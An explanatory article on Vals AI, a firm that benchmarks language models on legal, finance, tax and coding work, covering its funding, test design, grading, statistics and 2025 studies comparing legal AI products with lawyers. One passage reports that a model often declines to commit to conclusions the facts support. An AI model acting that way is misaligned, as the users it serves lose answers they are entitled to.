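# Vals AI: independent benchmarks of language models on professional work

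## What Vals AI is and who funds it

Vals AI is a company in San Francisco that tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on work from law, finance, tax, medicine and software engineering. It publishes the results as rankings. Model developers cite them when they release a new model, and some large companies use them to choose a model to build on. How much to rely on the rankings depends on how Vals scores the models, how well human professionals do the same work, and what ties Vals has to the firms it ranks.

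A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that testers can compare models. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

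Vals AI says it was founded to address much the same problems. Models master a test within months, after which it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. By Vals AI's count, no model had reached 20% on Vibe Code Bench, which requires models to build a working web application from scratch, six months before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90%. Tests that researchers publish openly also end up in training data, and model developers often write or run the tests themselves, then report the results that make their models look good.

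Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which can include any test that is free to download. Contamination can also happen indirectly, when a developer trains a model on text written by another model that had seen the test. To prevent contamination, Vals calculates the published scores for its own benchmarks from a private set of test questions that it never releases.

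Vals and its backers have an obvious interest in this diagnosis. The venture firm 8VC, which owns part of Vals, writes in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* (2026) that a developer publishing its own numbers "is reporting on an exam it wrote and studied for". But people with no stake in Vals had the same worries. QA Financial's *Industry on a mission*, a trade-press article from the spring of 2024, quotes the head of Cohere, itself a model developer, calling the testing of language models "a broken system". DeepLearning.AI's *Benchmarks for Industry* argued for private tests that same spring, but acknowledged that outsiders cannot inspect them, while an open benchmark benefits from public scrutiny and can be used by any developer.

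### The founders and the first four tests

Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive, and Langston Nashold, the chief technology officer, started Vals out of Stanford University. According to Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Investing in Vals*, a post from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, both studied computer science there and had worked together on measurement problems years before. Nashold previously worked at Meta, NVIDIA and the trading firm Hudson River Trading, among others, according to Wellfound's *Vals AI careers*.

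Accounts of how they left Stanford conflict. tech360.tv's *Startup Aims to Revolutionise AI Testing with Independent Evaluation System* (2024), a summary of Bloomberg's report on the launch, says the two dropped out of a master's program in AI and Rez Havaei joined them as founding engineer. QA Financial says all three completed the degree. The first account is more likely, since it is based on Bloomberg's report and QA Financial gets Havaei's first name wrong, but neither is conclusive.

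The founding year is uncertain. Sacra's *Vals AI*, an analyst's profile, gives 2024, while Simplify's *Vals AI*, a job site profile, gives 2023. Neither Krishnan's announcements nor his investors' posts give a year. The public launch is firmly dated to 11 April 2024, after a small preview earlier that year. Work on the preview may well have begun in 2023, which would explain both dates.

At launch, Vals ranked 15 models on four benchmarks. It had developed three of them with outside experts, and the fourth, LegalBench, was an existing open test of legal reasoning. *Benchmarks for Industry* recorded the scores below on launch day.

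| Benchmark | What it asked of a model | First place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractLaw | Find the passages of a contract that bear on a given term, edit excerpts, judge whether they meet a legal standard | Claude 3 Opus, 74.0% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 67.6% |
| CorpFin | Answer questions about a long commercial credit agreement | GPT-4, 64.8% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 61.4% |
| TaxEval | Calculate taxable income and rates; explain how tax rules apply to assets and accounting methods | GPT-4, 54.5% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 37.1% |
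| LegalBench | Reason about legal questions | Claude 3 Opus, 77.7% | Gemini Pro 1.0, 73.6% |

The tax results drew the most attention. The best model answered a little over half the questions correctly, Claude 3 Sonnet came third with barely more than a third, and Google's Gemini Pro got just under 32%. Claude 3 Sonnet also ranked third on contracts, but its score there was 30 points higher, so a buyer who knew only its rank would not have known how much worse it did on tax. According to tech360.tv, Krishnan compared a model to a well-educated person who still needs training in a specialty.

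Those scores quickly became outdated. Claude Fable 5 reached 88.56% on LegalBench in 2026, about 11 points above the 2024 leader. CorpFin and TaxEval now have second versions, whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones.

### Who put in the money

Sources disagree about the early funding as well. Sacra lists a single seed round of $5 million in April 2024, from 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, Sequoia Capital and Pear VC. Accounts closer to the events suggest two rounds. At the launch, Nashold told QA Financial that the company had raised pre-seed money from Pear and a Sequoia scout, someone who makes small early investments on the venture firm's behalf. 8VC says it led the seed round. One Wellfound profile, which carries the company's own early description of itself, dates the seed round to July 2024 and puts it in the "mid-seven figures". A second Wellfound profile, *Vals AI*, gives a total of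 $5 million.

The simplest explanation is that Vals AI raised a small pre-seed round before the launch and a seed round led by 8VC in the months after it, for about $5 million in total. Sequoia's part appears to be an investment by one of its scouts, a much smaller role than a reader would infer from Sacra's list of investors.

Two years later, on 13 August 2026, Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* that Vals had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. ("Series A" is the usual name for a start-up's first big round of venture capital.) Andreessen Horowitz led the round. 8VC and Bloomberg Beta invested again, and HRT Ventures and NextLadder Ventures invested for the first time. HRT Ventures belongs to Hudson River Trading, Nashold's former employer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), which advised Vals on the deal, also lists Pear VC as a returning investor,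 but Krishnan's post does not mention Pear.

In the same post, Krishnan writes that revenue had grown eightfold "compared with all of 2025", the number of customers had doubled, and the team had tripled in six months. These are the company's own figures, and they are hard to use because Krishnan gives neither the 2025 revenue nor the period of 2026 he compares it with. The business could still be small after an eightfold rise. The staff was small when the company was at the seed stage, with one to ten people according to Wellfound, and Simplify now puts it at 11 to 50.

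Vals has a few dozen people at most, but Krishnan also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in their model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a new model. He adds that Vals has supported the US Department of Commerce and members of Congress who work on AI policy.

### What it sells and what it gives away

The leaderboards are free to read. Most of the company's own benchmarks have a public sample of questions, and every leaderboard has a page describing its method. Vals AI has also released some of its testing software, including Valkyrie, which runs long tests on many machines, and a library for calling models from different developers in one standard way.

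Vals AI's income comes from private work. Sacra describes a platform where customers build their own test suites. Each test pairs a realistic input, such as an image of a mortgage document, with checks for what a correct answer must contain or leave out. Customers can run a suite on a standard model or their own application, or upload existing answers for Vals to grade. A language model does much of the grading, and the software sends answers with doubtful grades to a human reviewer. Customers can also connect a suite to their code so that every change to the product triggers new tests.

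As a second product, Vals licenses a private validation set to companies for their own testing. These questions are unpublished and separate from the test set, which Vals keeps to itself. Vals offers statistical evidence that results on the validation set track results on the test set, so a company can estimate how its system would do on the test set without seeing those questions.

Vals Smith, which became generally available on the day of the Series A, makes coding tests out of a customer's own software. It turns past code changes that the customer's programmers accepted into tasks, and checks a model's attempt at each one with hidden tests. A bank that wants to know which model works best on its own code learns little from a ranking based on someone else's. New users get 120 free credits.

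Vals publishes no price list. Sacra describes negotiated contracts that combine a subscription with usage fees, and lists model developers, large financial institutions and hospital systems among the customers. By that account, some of the developers Vals ranks are also its customers. Sacra thinks the free rankings mainly serve to build the trust that helps Vals sell private tests. Sacra is an outside analyst and gives no revenue breakdown to support this interpretation, but it fits a company whose best-known product is free.

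### From exam questions to a day's work

Vals AI says it had 42 benchmarks by 16 November 2026, up from four in 2024. Some are well-known academic tests that it did not create, such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro. These are open exams of the kind Vals criticizes. Vals tests every model itself with the same software and settings, so the conditions are equal, but it cannot prevent contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the questions in training.

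The kind of test Vals builds has changed, as its tax benchmarks show. In TaxEval, a model answered a question and Vals graded the reply. Tax Agent Bench, from 2026, gives a model a research question in US corporate tax law and tools for looking up sources. The model works as an agent, meaning it decides for itself what to search for and read over many steps, and then submits one written answer. Vals grades that answer against an expert's list of required points and checks that the citations are real.

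Vals AI's finance benchmarks have changed in the same way. Finance Agent v2 covers the core tasks of a financial analyst, from finding figures in company disclosures to comparing firms and building forecasts. The Excel Modeling Benchmark tests whether models can build the spreadsheets that investment bankers use to value a company or plan a buyout. When Vals AI released it, the leading model passed 87% of the checks on formulas but only 61% of the checks on numbers, so it was better at structuring a spreadsheet than at getting the values right. It would be hard to show that difference with a short-answer test.

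Legal Research Bench requires models to search case law and the web to answer realistic questions from eight areas of US legal practice. Practicing lawyers wrote the grading criteria and reviewed one another's work. The top score was 43.75% at first, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon later reached 56.25%. Vals also runs a test from Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, in which an agent must complete a legal task using documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Vals has tested finished legal products as well as models and agents, and its two reports in 2025 covered those products.

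Vals removed CaseLaw, a set of questions on Canadian court cases, from its composite rankings because the test no longer separated models, and later replaced CorpFin with the Excel benchmark for the same reason. The top score was about 79% on CaseLaw when Vals dropped it and about 73% on CorpFin, so neither fits Li and colleagues' explanation for such retirements, that a benchmark has done its job once every system scores nearly perfectly. Models had similar scores while still getting a fifth or more of the questions wrong, which could mean that the remaining questions are very hard or that some of them are faulty.

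A newer group of tests concerns people who cannot afford a professional. Public Benefits Bench, which Vals built with the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America, has 459 scenarios about SNAP, the US food-aid program. The best model at the benchmark's release got 71.7% right, and Vals concluded that none was reliable enough to give guidance on SNAP. On Immigration Bench, models met 64.0% of the grading points on established immigration law but 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. In Financial Coaching Bench, a model advises a simulated household on a money problem. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) reports that about 95% of the points models lost on that benchmark were for advice they omitted or gave only in part. NextLadder, one of the new investors in Vals, supported the benchmark. The default models in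 ChatGPT and in Google's free products, which households with no money to spare are likely to use, ranked 25th to 28th out of 28.

The last group covers what Vals calls frontier risk, the dangers of the most capable systems. CyberBench tests whether an agent can reproduce crashes in open-source software and fix the flaws that cause them. SAFE-Teen uses 106 scenarios written by clinicians to test how chatbots respond to teenagers seeking mental health help. Models failed 43.3% of its safety checks, and 24.9% when their instructions took account of teenage users.

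The RSI Index, which Vals developed with the computing company CoreWeave, is the benchmark that differs most from the tax questions of 2024. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that build better AI systems. Models get 12 to 30 hours to do research on language models without help, and Vals scores their results against human records on five tasks. At the launch in August 2026, every model Vals tested beat the mid-ranking human entries, but none matched the best.

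## How a Vals score is made and what it shows

Finance Agent is a good example of how a Vals score is made, because Vals published a research paper on the benchmark's first version. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes a test of the research that junior analysts do in public companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Vals paid for the study.

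### From an expert's answer to a score

Finance professionals from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms sorted common analyst tasks into nine categories and wrote 537 questions. They supplied an answer to each question, along with the documents it depends on and the steps that lead to it. The three easiest categories, which cover finding a number, summarizing a passage and simple arithmetic, contain 282 questions. The 141 questions of medium difficulty include working out whether a company beat its own forecasts, and the 114 hard ones include financial modeling and comparisons between companies. A second expert checked every question and its calculations, and the team corrected or dropped the faulty ones.

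Vals then published 50 of the questions, set aside 150 as a private validation set and kept 337 as the private test set. The 2025 paper, unlike the leaderboard, reports results on all 537 questions, because Vals had not yet published any of them.

The models' accuracy on the validation questions and on the test questions had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. But their accuracy ranged from under 3% to nearly 47%, and with such a wide spread the correlation would stay high even if the leading models swapped places. So a company cannot tell from the validation set whether its system would beat a close rival on the test.

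Each model works through the same harness, which in 2025 offered four tools: Google search, a search of the SEC's filings database, a tool that saves the text of a web page, and a tool for asking questions about the saved text. The harness tries again if an outside service is overloaded, but a model that sends a faulty request gets an error message and has to recover by itself.

Some weak models failed at this stage, before they reached any financial analysis. Llama 4 Maverick tried to extract information from documents that did not exist. GPT-4o mini made almost 25 tool calls per question, often repeating a search that had just failed.

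Grading starts from a rubric. GPT-4o turned each expert's answer into a list of checks, and Bigeard and colleagues reviewed the lists by hand. One question asks how gross profit per vehicle at Carvana, a used-car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. The expert's two-sentence answer became five checks:

1. Gross profit per vehicle was $2,852 in 2019.
2. It was $7,196 in 2024.
3. It grew by 20.3% a year on average, with compounding.
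4. Better operations and technology contributed to the rise.
5. So did new products, such as origination fees on loans.

A language model grades the reply, looking for each point separately. It also checks for contradictions by comparing the whole reply with the whole expert answer. A reply that gives $7,196 in one sentence and a different figure for 2024 in the next would pass the check for that figure but fail the contradiction check. In the 2025 version, a model had to pass every check to get the question right, so a reply with correct figures but only one of the two causes scored zero.

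Anyone can verify the first three points in Carvana's filings. The last two are one analyst's view of why profit rose, and another competent analyst might have picked different causes. A model that fails those two has given a different answer from the expert's, but that answer may not be wrong.

### The 2025 results and the versions since

OpenAI's o3 came first in 2025 with 46.8%, at an average of $3.79 and about three minutes per question. The experts had taken 16.8 minutes per question, which Bigeard and colleagues priced at $25.66. The 46.8% averages the nine categories with equal weight. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a slightly larger share of all questions correctly than o3, 52.0% to 51.4%, and cost $1.02 per question.

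The comparison understates the cost of using the models because it leaves out the time for review. Since o3 got about half the questions wrong, someone would have to check its answers before using them.

By 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 with 69.47%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 67.85%. Fable 5.2 cost $4.83 per question. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model with downloadable weights, came sixth with 67.54% and cost $0.18 per question.

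It would be a mistake to subtract 46.8 from 69.47 and call the result progress, because Vals changed the test three times in between.

| Version | Private test questions | Who grades | How a reply earns credit | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2025) | 337 | A model grader | All checks must pass | o3, 46.8% (on all 537 questions) |
| 1.1 (early 2026) | 337 | GPT-5.2, taking the most common of three verdicts | One score per question, with clearer rules on rounding | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.37% |
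| 2 (May 2026) | 450 | A jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Partial credit, unless a "dealbreaker" check fails | Gemini 4 Argon, 65.40% |
| 2.1 (October 2026) | 450 (Vals announced no change) | A new jury | Revised rubrics | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.47% |

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* describes the first update, for which the data company AfterQuery had finance experts check the questions. Vals also replaced the search tool and reran every model. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* describes a larger update, which replaced most of the easy retrieval questions with harder categories, required more exact figures and added a calculator and a tool for share prices. Version 2 also introduced dealbreakers, facts so central that a reply without them scores zero. Models tested on both versions scored about 14 points lower on average on version 2.

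Scores went back up in version 2.1, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 58.59% to 67.85%, while Gemini 4 Argon rose from 65.40% to 67.66%. Argon went from almost seven points ahead of Opus 5.5 to 0.2 points behind. Vals AI had changed the questions, the rubrics and the jury at the same time, and has not explained which change helped Opus so much more. The two models' relative scores shifted by seven points, more than the gap between first and twentieth place on version 2.1, so decisions about questions and grading can affect a model's rank as much as differences between models do.

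### How much a difference in score means

Even with a fixed version, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error estimates how much. For a benchmark that it runs once, Vals AI's *Methodology* gives the usual formula:

SE = s / √n

Here n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, which measures how widely they vary. If each answer is marked either right or wrong and the model gets a share p right, s is close to √(p(1 − p)). For a score of 69%, the standard error is then about 2.5 points on the original 337 test questions and about 2.2 points on the 450 questions of version 2. Partial credit can only make it smaller.

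First and eighth place on version 2.1 are 2.3 points apart. Both scores are uncertain, and if they came from separate tests, the standard error of their difference would be √2 times that of one score, or about 3.1 points. Statisticians usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. By that rule, a model would have to score about six points below Fable 5.2 to be clearly worse, and every model down to 18th place is closer than that.

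This is too pessimistic, because all the models answer the same questions. A test that happens to contain many hard questions lowers every score, and subtracting one score from another largely cancels the effect. The uncertainty in the gap depends on how often two models get different results on the same question. Suppose two models differ on 50 of 450 questions, and the first is right on 30 of those and the second on 20. The gap is 10 questions, or 2.2 points, and its standard error is about 1.6 points. That is half the earlier figure, but still too large to establish which model is better. If they differed on only 14 questions and split them 12 to 2, the gap would still be 2.2 points, but the standard error would be about 0.8, and the first model would very probably be better. The leaderboard lists only averages, so a reader cannot tell which case applies to Fable 5.2 and its rivals.

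The error bars that Vals publishes for Finance Agent do not help much here because they only measure how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same test. Since version 2, Vals has run each model three times and calculated the standard error from the differences between the runs. A model that scored exactly 67% three times would have an error bar of zero, even though it would have scored differently on another set of 450 questions.

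For benchmarks with a single run, Vals AI states that the error bars leave out the effects of different prompts, random seeds and deployment settings, as well as the randomness in a model's own output. Neither this method nor the one for repeated runs covers the choice of rubric or grader, which mattered a great deal in the move to version 2.1.

### The Vals Index

Finance Agent is also part of the Vals Index, the company's best-known number. The index combines eight benchmarks from four sectors and weights each sector by its share of US GDP.

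| Sector | Benchmarks (averaged) | Weight | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Finance Agent, Excel Modeling Benchmark | 8.0 | 52% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Vibe Code Bench, Code Migration | 5.6 | 37% |
| Legal | Legal Research Bench, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 1.2 | 8% |
| Tax | Tax Agent Bench | 0.5 | 3% |

The weights add up to 15.3, so the index is (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × legal + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3. Claude Fable 5.2 averages 73.4% in finance, 78.2% in coding, 25.6% in law and 32.1% in tax, which gives it an index of 70.06%. That put it first on 25 November 2026, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index*, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 69.45% and Gemini 4 Neon with 69.23%. The top five were within 1.4 points of one another.

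This ranking is a poor guide for a law firm. Law counts for so little in it that Fable 5.2 leads despite scoring 5.0% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, where Gemini 4 Argon scores 27.1%. When Vals released a separate index for legal work in the fall of 2026, Sonnet 5.5 was first on the main index and 20th on the legal one.

The 5.0% also needs interpretation, because Harvey's benchmark gives credit for a task only if every part of it is right. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 6.67% on it while meeting 86.57% of the individual criteria. How useful that model's work is depends on how much effort a lawyer needs to find and fix the remaining errors, which neither percentage measures.

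Vals AI calls its GDP weighting "a vast oversimplification". A sector's size shows how much money is at stake there, but not how much of its work resembles the benchmark. To weight coding, Vals uses the whole information sector, which also includes publishing and telecommunications.

The index is also sensitive to grading. In November 2026 Vals adopted a stricter standard for Vibe Code Bench and regraded the applications that models had already built. Fable 5.2 fell from 93.77% to 83.5% on that benchmark and from 71.31% to 70.06% on the index. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, which had been 0.02 points apart, swapped second and third place.

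### From a score to professional ability

Bigeard and colleagues conclude that their results show "a substantial gap between AI and human expert performance", but they did not measure the experts' accuracy. Their results table gives only the experts' time and cost. The experts' answers are the answer key, so they are correct by definition. To measure human accuracy, Vals would have to give the questions to other analysts who had not seen the answers and grade them by the same rubric. Those analysts might well score below 100%, especially on checks like the last two for Carvana. Without their scores, nobody can tell whether a junior analyst would score well above 69% or below it.

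The questions are also short compared with much professional work. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested models on 21 complete private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average, compared with under 17 minutes for a Finance Agent question in 2025. The best model met 57.6% of the criteria. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed a decision but didn't use it. Separate questions give a model fewer chances to make the second kind of mistake.

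An overall score can hide very uneven abilities. In June 2026 the leading model scored 57.86% overall on version 2. The best models scored above 70% on questions about earnings and basic company facts, but none scored above 23% on financial modeling or on analyzing the prices paid in past takeovers, so a bank that wanted help with takeovers would have learned little from the overall score.

The 2025 study also did not check the sources that models were asked to cite. A model could invent a reference and still get full marks if its figure was right. That would be unacceptable from an analyst, whose colleagues need to trace the figure. Vals now requires real citations in Tax Agent Bench.

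#### Does the grader agree with people?

A model grader saves much expert time, but it can misjudge a reply. Finance experts could test it by grading a sample of replies and counting how often the model grader agrees with them. Neither the 2025 paper nor the methods published for versions 1.1 and 2 report this agreement rate. Using three verdicts instead of one reduces random errors, and a jury of models from three developers should reduce the effect of any model's tendency to favor replies like its own. Neither step corrects an error in the rubric or one that all the graders share.

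One of Vals AI's published examples suggests that rubrics can be wrong. The question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates when they spend less than a minimum share of premiums on care. The model replied that Centene as a whole was above the threshold in both years, but that some of its local plans were not and had paid rebates, including $87.5 million in Missouri. The rubric required the answer that Centene owed nothing in either year, so the model failed two checks and scored 60%. US rules apply the threshold separately by state and type of plan, so the model's answer looks better than the expert's.

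#### The case of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, ranks 27th on Finance Agent with 60.75%. Yet it ranks eighth on the Vals Index, and its 76.0% on the Excel benchmark is within 1.4 points of the best score. Vals has not explained the difference. OpenAI's other models also rank low on Finance Agent, where the highest of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, is 21st. OpenAI ranked low before the latest grading changes too, with GPT-6 Sol 37th of 68 on version 2.

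Vals AI has not directly explained Astra's rank in finance. It did find that another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, "often declines to commit to a conclusion the facts support" on legal and tax questions, and so misses statements that the rubric requires. Vals has not reported that Astra does the same in finance, but if it does, its rank partly reflects cautious answers.

The harness is another possible cause. The same tools may not suit all models equally, and Bigeard and colleagues acknowledged that their harness was simpler than the systems AI companies build for their own products. In a separate experiment, Vals AI kept the model and tasks fixed and replaced the model's own web search with a tool from the search company Exa. On finance tasks, Grok 4.5's score rose from 32.1% to 41.9% and Claude Fable 5's from 44.8% to 53.6%.

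Sonwalkar ran each model in the harness designed for it, and GPT-6 Astra, which is 31st on Finance Agent, came first. This fits the idea that Finance Agent's harness lowers the scores of OpenAI's models, but it is weak evidence because the tasks were different, there were only 21 of them, and the top four entries were too close to separate statistically.

### What a private test set protects against

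*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites several studies in which models did well on GSM-8K, a public set of school math problems, but much worse once researchers altered the problems slightly. A model that had learned the math should have been able to solve the altered problems too. Developers cannot download the questions in a private test set to train or practice on. Vals AI goes further in *About Vals*, writing that its private sets prevent "training to the test set".

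Keeping the test set private doesn't keep the questions from the developers of closed models. To test a closed model, Vals has to send the questions to servers that the developer or its cloud provider runs, and a developer that stored them could train later models on them. The answers are exposed too, because the graders need the rubric, and version 2's graders came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models are all on the leaderboard. There is no evidence that any of these companies has used Vals questions in this way, but only their own policies and the risk of being caught stop them.

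Google DeepMind (2026) described a possible technical solution in August, a "double-blind" evaluation in which the model answers the test questions inside a sealed computing environment. The tester cannot see the model's parameters, Google cannot see the questions, and both can verify this cryptographically. Vals does not mention such an arrangement in its published methods.

Even if the questions are private, a model may also have been trained on the public documents that contain the answers. Finance Agent is meant to test whether a model can find facts in company filings, which anyone can download, including developers collecting training data. Because of this, Bigeard and colleagues had their experts concentrate on documents from 2024 onward, which most models of the time had not seen in training. Models released in late 2026 may have been trained on many of them. Such a model could give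 Carvana's 2024 profit per vehicle from memory and get full marks without searching the filings.

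## How legal AI products compared with lawyers in the 2025 reports

Vals published the Vals Legal AI Report (VLAIR) in February 2025 and extended it to legal research in October 2025. In both studies, lawyers answered the same questions as the AI products, and Vals calls the lawyers' score the Lawyer Baseline. Finance Agent, by contrast, measures how often a model matches an expert's answer but not how often another analyst would.

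The leaderboards rank models, but VLAIR tested products that law firms can buy. A product combines one or more models with other software, which may read scanned pages, search a legal database or break a task into steps. According to Vals AI, the product Harvey Assistant calls its models between 30 and 1,500 times for each query. Harvey Assistant's score therefore measures the whole product, not how well the underlying models would do alone or in a competitor's software.

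### The lawyers behind the baseline

For the February study, Cognia Law, a company that supplies lawyers for outsourced work, recruited independent lawyers. Vals asked for "average" lawyers with the right skills for the tasks. The lawyers received the same questions, instructions and documents as the products and had two weeks to reply in writing. The work looked like an ordinary client assignment, and they did not know it was part of a study. They worked without generative AI but could use tools such as Google.

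For the October report, a US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in client research. The terms described in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) were similar. The lawyers received identical questions, had two weeks to answer them, and could use any research tool that did not use generative AI. Vals does not say whether these lawyers knew about the study, and it has not published how many lawyers were in either group.

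In the February study, a model graded each answer against a rubric, and Vals reviewed the failing scores. In the October study, lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which came from people. At least two of them scored each answer, and a third checked every score of zero.

### February: seven tasks

Eight law firms, four of them anonymous, contributed more than 500 samples, each with a question, an ideal answer and criteria for judging a reply. Most came from the Am Law 100, the highest-earning US firms. Vals left legal research for a separate study, and the seven remaining tasks have 240 questions in total.

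Harvey, Thomson Reuters (CoCounsel), vLex (Vincent AI) and the start-up Vecflow (Oliver) took part. Each vendor chose which tasks to enter.

| Task | Questions | Products | Best product | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 30 | 4 | Harvey, 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Answering questions about a document | 30 | 4 | Harvey, 94.8% | 70.1% |
| Summarizing documents | 20 | 4 | CoCounsel, 77.2% | 50.3% |
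| Redlining (proposing or reviewing contract changes) | 20 | 2 | Harvey, 65.0% | 79.7% |
| Analyzing court transcripts | 30 | 2 | Harvey, 77.8% | 53.7% |
| Building a chronology | 10 | 3 | Harvey, 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Researching SEC filings | 100 | 1 | Oliver, 55.2% | 70.1% |

Sources differ on how many of these tasks Vincent AI entered. The legal technology blog LawSites gives six, as does a passage in the report that counts legal research, but the results table and Vals AI's *Vincent AI* (2025) give five. Vals AI also gives two redlining scores for Harvey, 65.0% in the table and 59.4% in the text, both below the lawyers' score. The lower figure is probably right, because it corresponds to 41 of the task's 69 checks, while no whole number of checks gives 65.0%.

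Harvey's four-point lead in data extraction could easily be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, which makes the standard error of the difference about 4.5. Its lead of almost 25 points on document questions is much more reliable. Vals calculated the error bars as if all 77 checks in that task were independent, although checks on the same question often pass or fail together. But even if each of the 30 questions counted only once, the lead would be more than two and a half standard errors.

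The lawyers lost many points on document questions because their answers were brief. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly answered that it could, but left out that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the problem first. Every product's answer included this detail.

In redlining, the products had trouble telling new text from old. One question used a license agreement with one added clause. The lawyers found the clause and explained its effect. Vincent AI could not tell what had changed and asked for the two versions separately, while Harvey listed the new clause along with many changes that nobody had made. Vals tested both products' general assistants because the questions were too open-ended for their dedicated redlining features, so the scores may understate what the products can do.

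The comparison on SEC filings research was uneven in another way. Many questions did not identify the type of filing that held the answer. The lawyers could look for clues on Google and then search the SEC's database, but Vals was unsure whether the products had access to every type of filing. Some of Oliver's 15-point deficit may therefore come from a lack of access to the right filings.

The products were much faster than the lawyers in every comparison. Vals AI estimates that the slowest worked at six times the lawyers' speed and the fastest at 80 times, based on times the lawyers reported themselves.

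### October: 200 research questions

The second study used 200 questions about US federal and state law, though Vals later discarded one because of an error in its wording. The products were Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, all built for lawyers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Vals collected their answers in the first three weeks of July 2025, submitting each question at least three times.

Graders scored each answer on three criteria. The table shows the weight of each criterion and the results for the lawyers and for Counsel Stack, which came first. The figures are from Vals AI's *Counsel Stack* (2025).

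| Criterion | What graders looked for | Weight | Counsel Stack | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A correct answer with no significant errors or omissions | 50% | 81% | 71% |
| Authoritativeness | Valid citations to the relevant law | 40% | 77% | 68% |
| Appropriateness | A clear answer, ready to send to a colleague or client | 10% | 71% | 60% |

Counsel Stack's weighted score is 0.5 × 81 + 0.4 × 77 + 0.1 × 71 = 78.4, which Vals rounds to 78%. With the same weights, the lawyers score 68.7, or 69%. Alexi scored 77%, Midpage 76% and ChatGPT 74%.

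ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average for the three legal products. The legal products scored six points higher on average for citations, which Vals attributes to their databases of legal sources. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information, because it searched the open web.

The differences among the products are too small to rank them. With about 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores could be as high as 4.4 points, though it is probably lower because the products and lawyers answered the same questions. Counsel Stack's lead over the lawyers is about twice that upper limit, while ChatGPT's five-point lead is much less certain.

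Vals also reports that the products' average beat the lawyers on 150 questions. The average margin was 31 points where the products won and 9 points where the lawyers won. These figures would put the products about 21 points ahead across all questions, but in the overall scores the four products averaged only about 7 points more than the lawyers. Vals does not explain the discrepancy. It may have calculated the margins differently, for example by using the best product on each question.

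The lawyers scored zero less often than the products, so more of their answers were at least partly correct. One question asked about a California remedy when "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognized that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them mistook it for a question about real estate. The lawyers did worse on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofits. They gave the general rule without explaining the exceptions and scored 18%, while every product scored at least 80%.

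### Who withdrew, and how that affects the results

Vals tests a product only with the vendor's consent, partly because it wanted to test products only on work they were designed to do and needed vendors' help to connect to them. It also let vendors withdraw at any time before publication. Vals gives no separate reason for this, but it probably made vendors more willing to enter.

LexisNexis, one of the largest providers of legal research, withdrew its Lexis+ AI from three tasks after Vals wrote the February report. Harvey withdrew from the SEC filings research task, and vLex withdrew from the chronology task. Vals does not explain any of these decisions or state whether LexisNexis had seen its scores. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would take the LexisNexis withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a sign of bad results.

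The October study included no results from the three biggest research platforms. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawSites that they had not opted in, and gave no reason (*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Its spokesperson said the study was not designed for enterprise AI tools and that vLex was open to joining others that suited it better.

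Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one large vendor took part and then did not want its results published. It suggests several possible motives: products change a lot in the three months between testing and publication, some tasks may suit a competitor better, and a famous brand has more to lose from finishing even one point behind. It considers the first complaint fair but notes that the delay affected every vendor equally.

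When products withdraw, the published scores may no longer represent the market, even if each score is correct. Suppose five products score 82, 76, 73, 58 and 51, and lawyers score 70. The products average 68, slightly below the lawyers. If the two weakest withdraw after seeing their scores, the published average is 77, and legal AI appears to beat lawyers comfortably.

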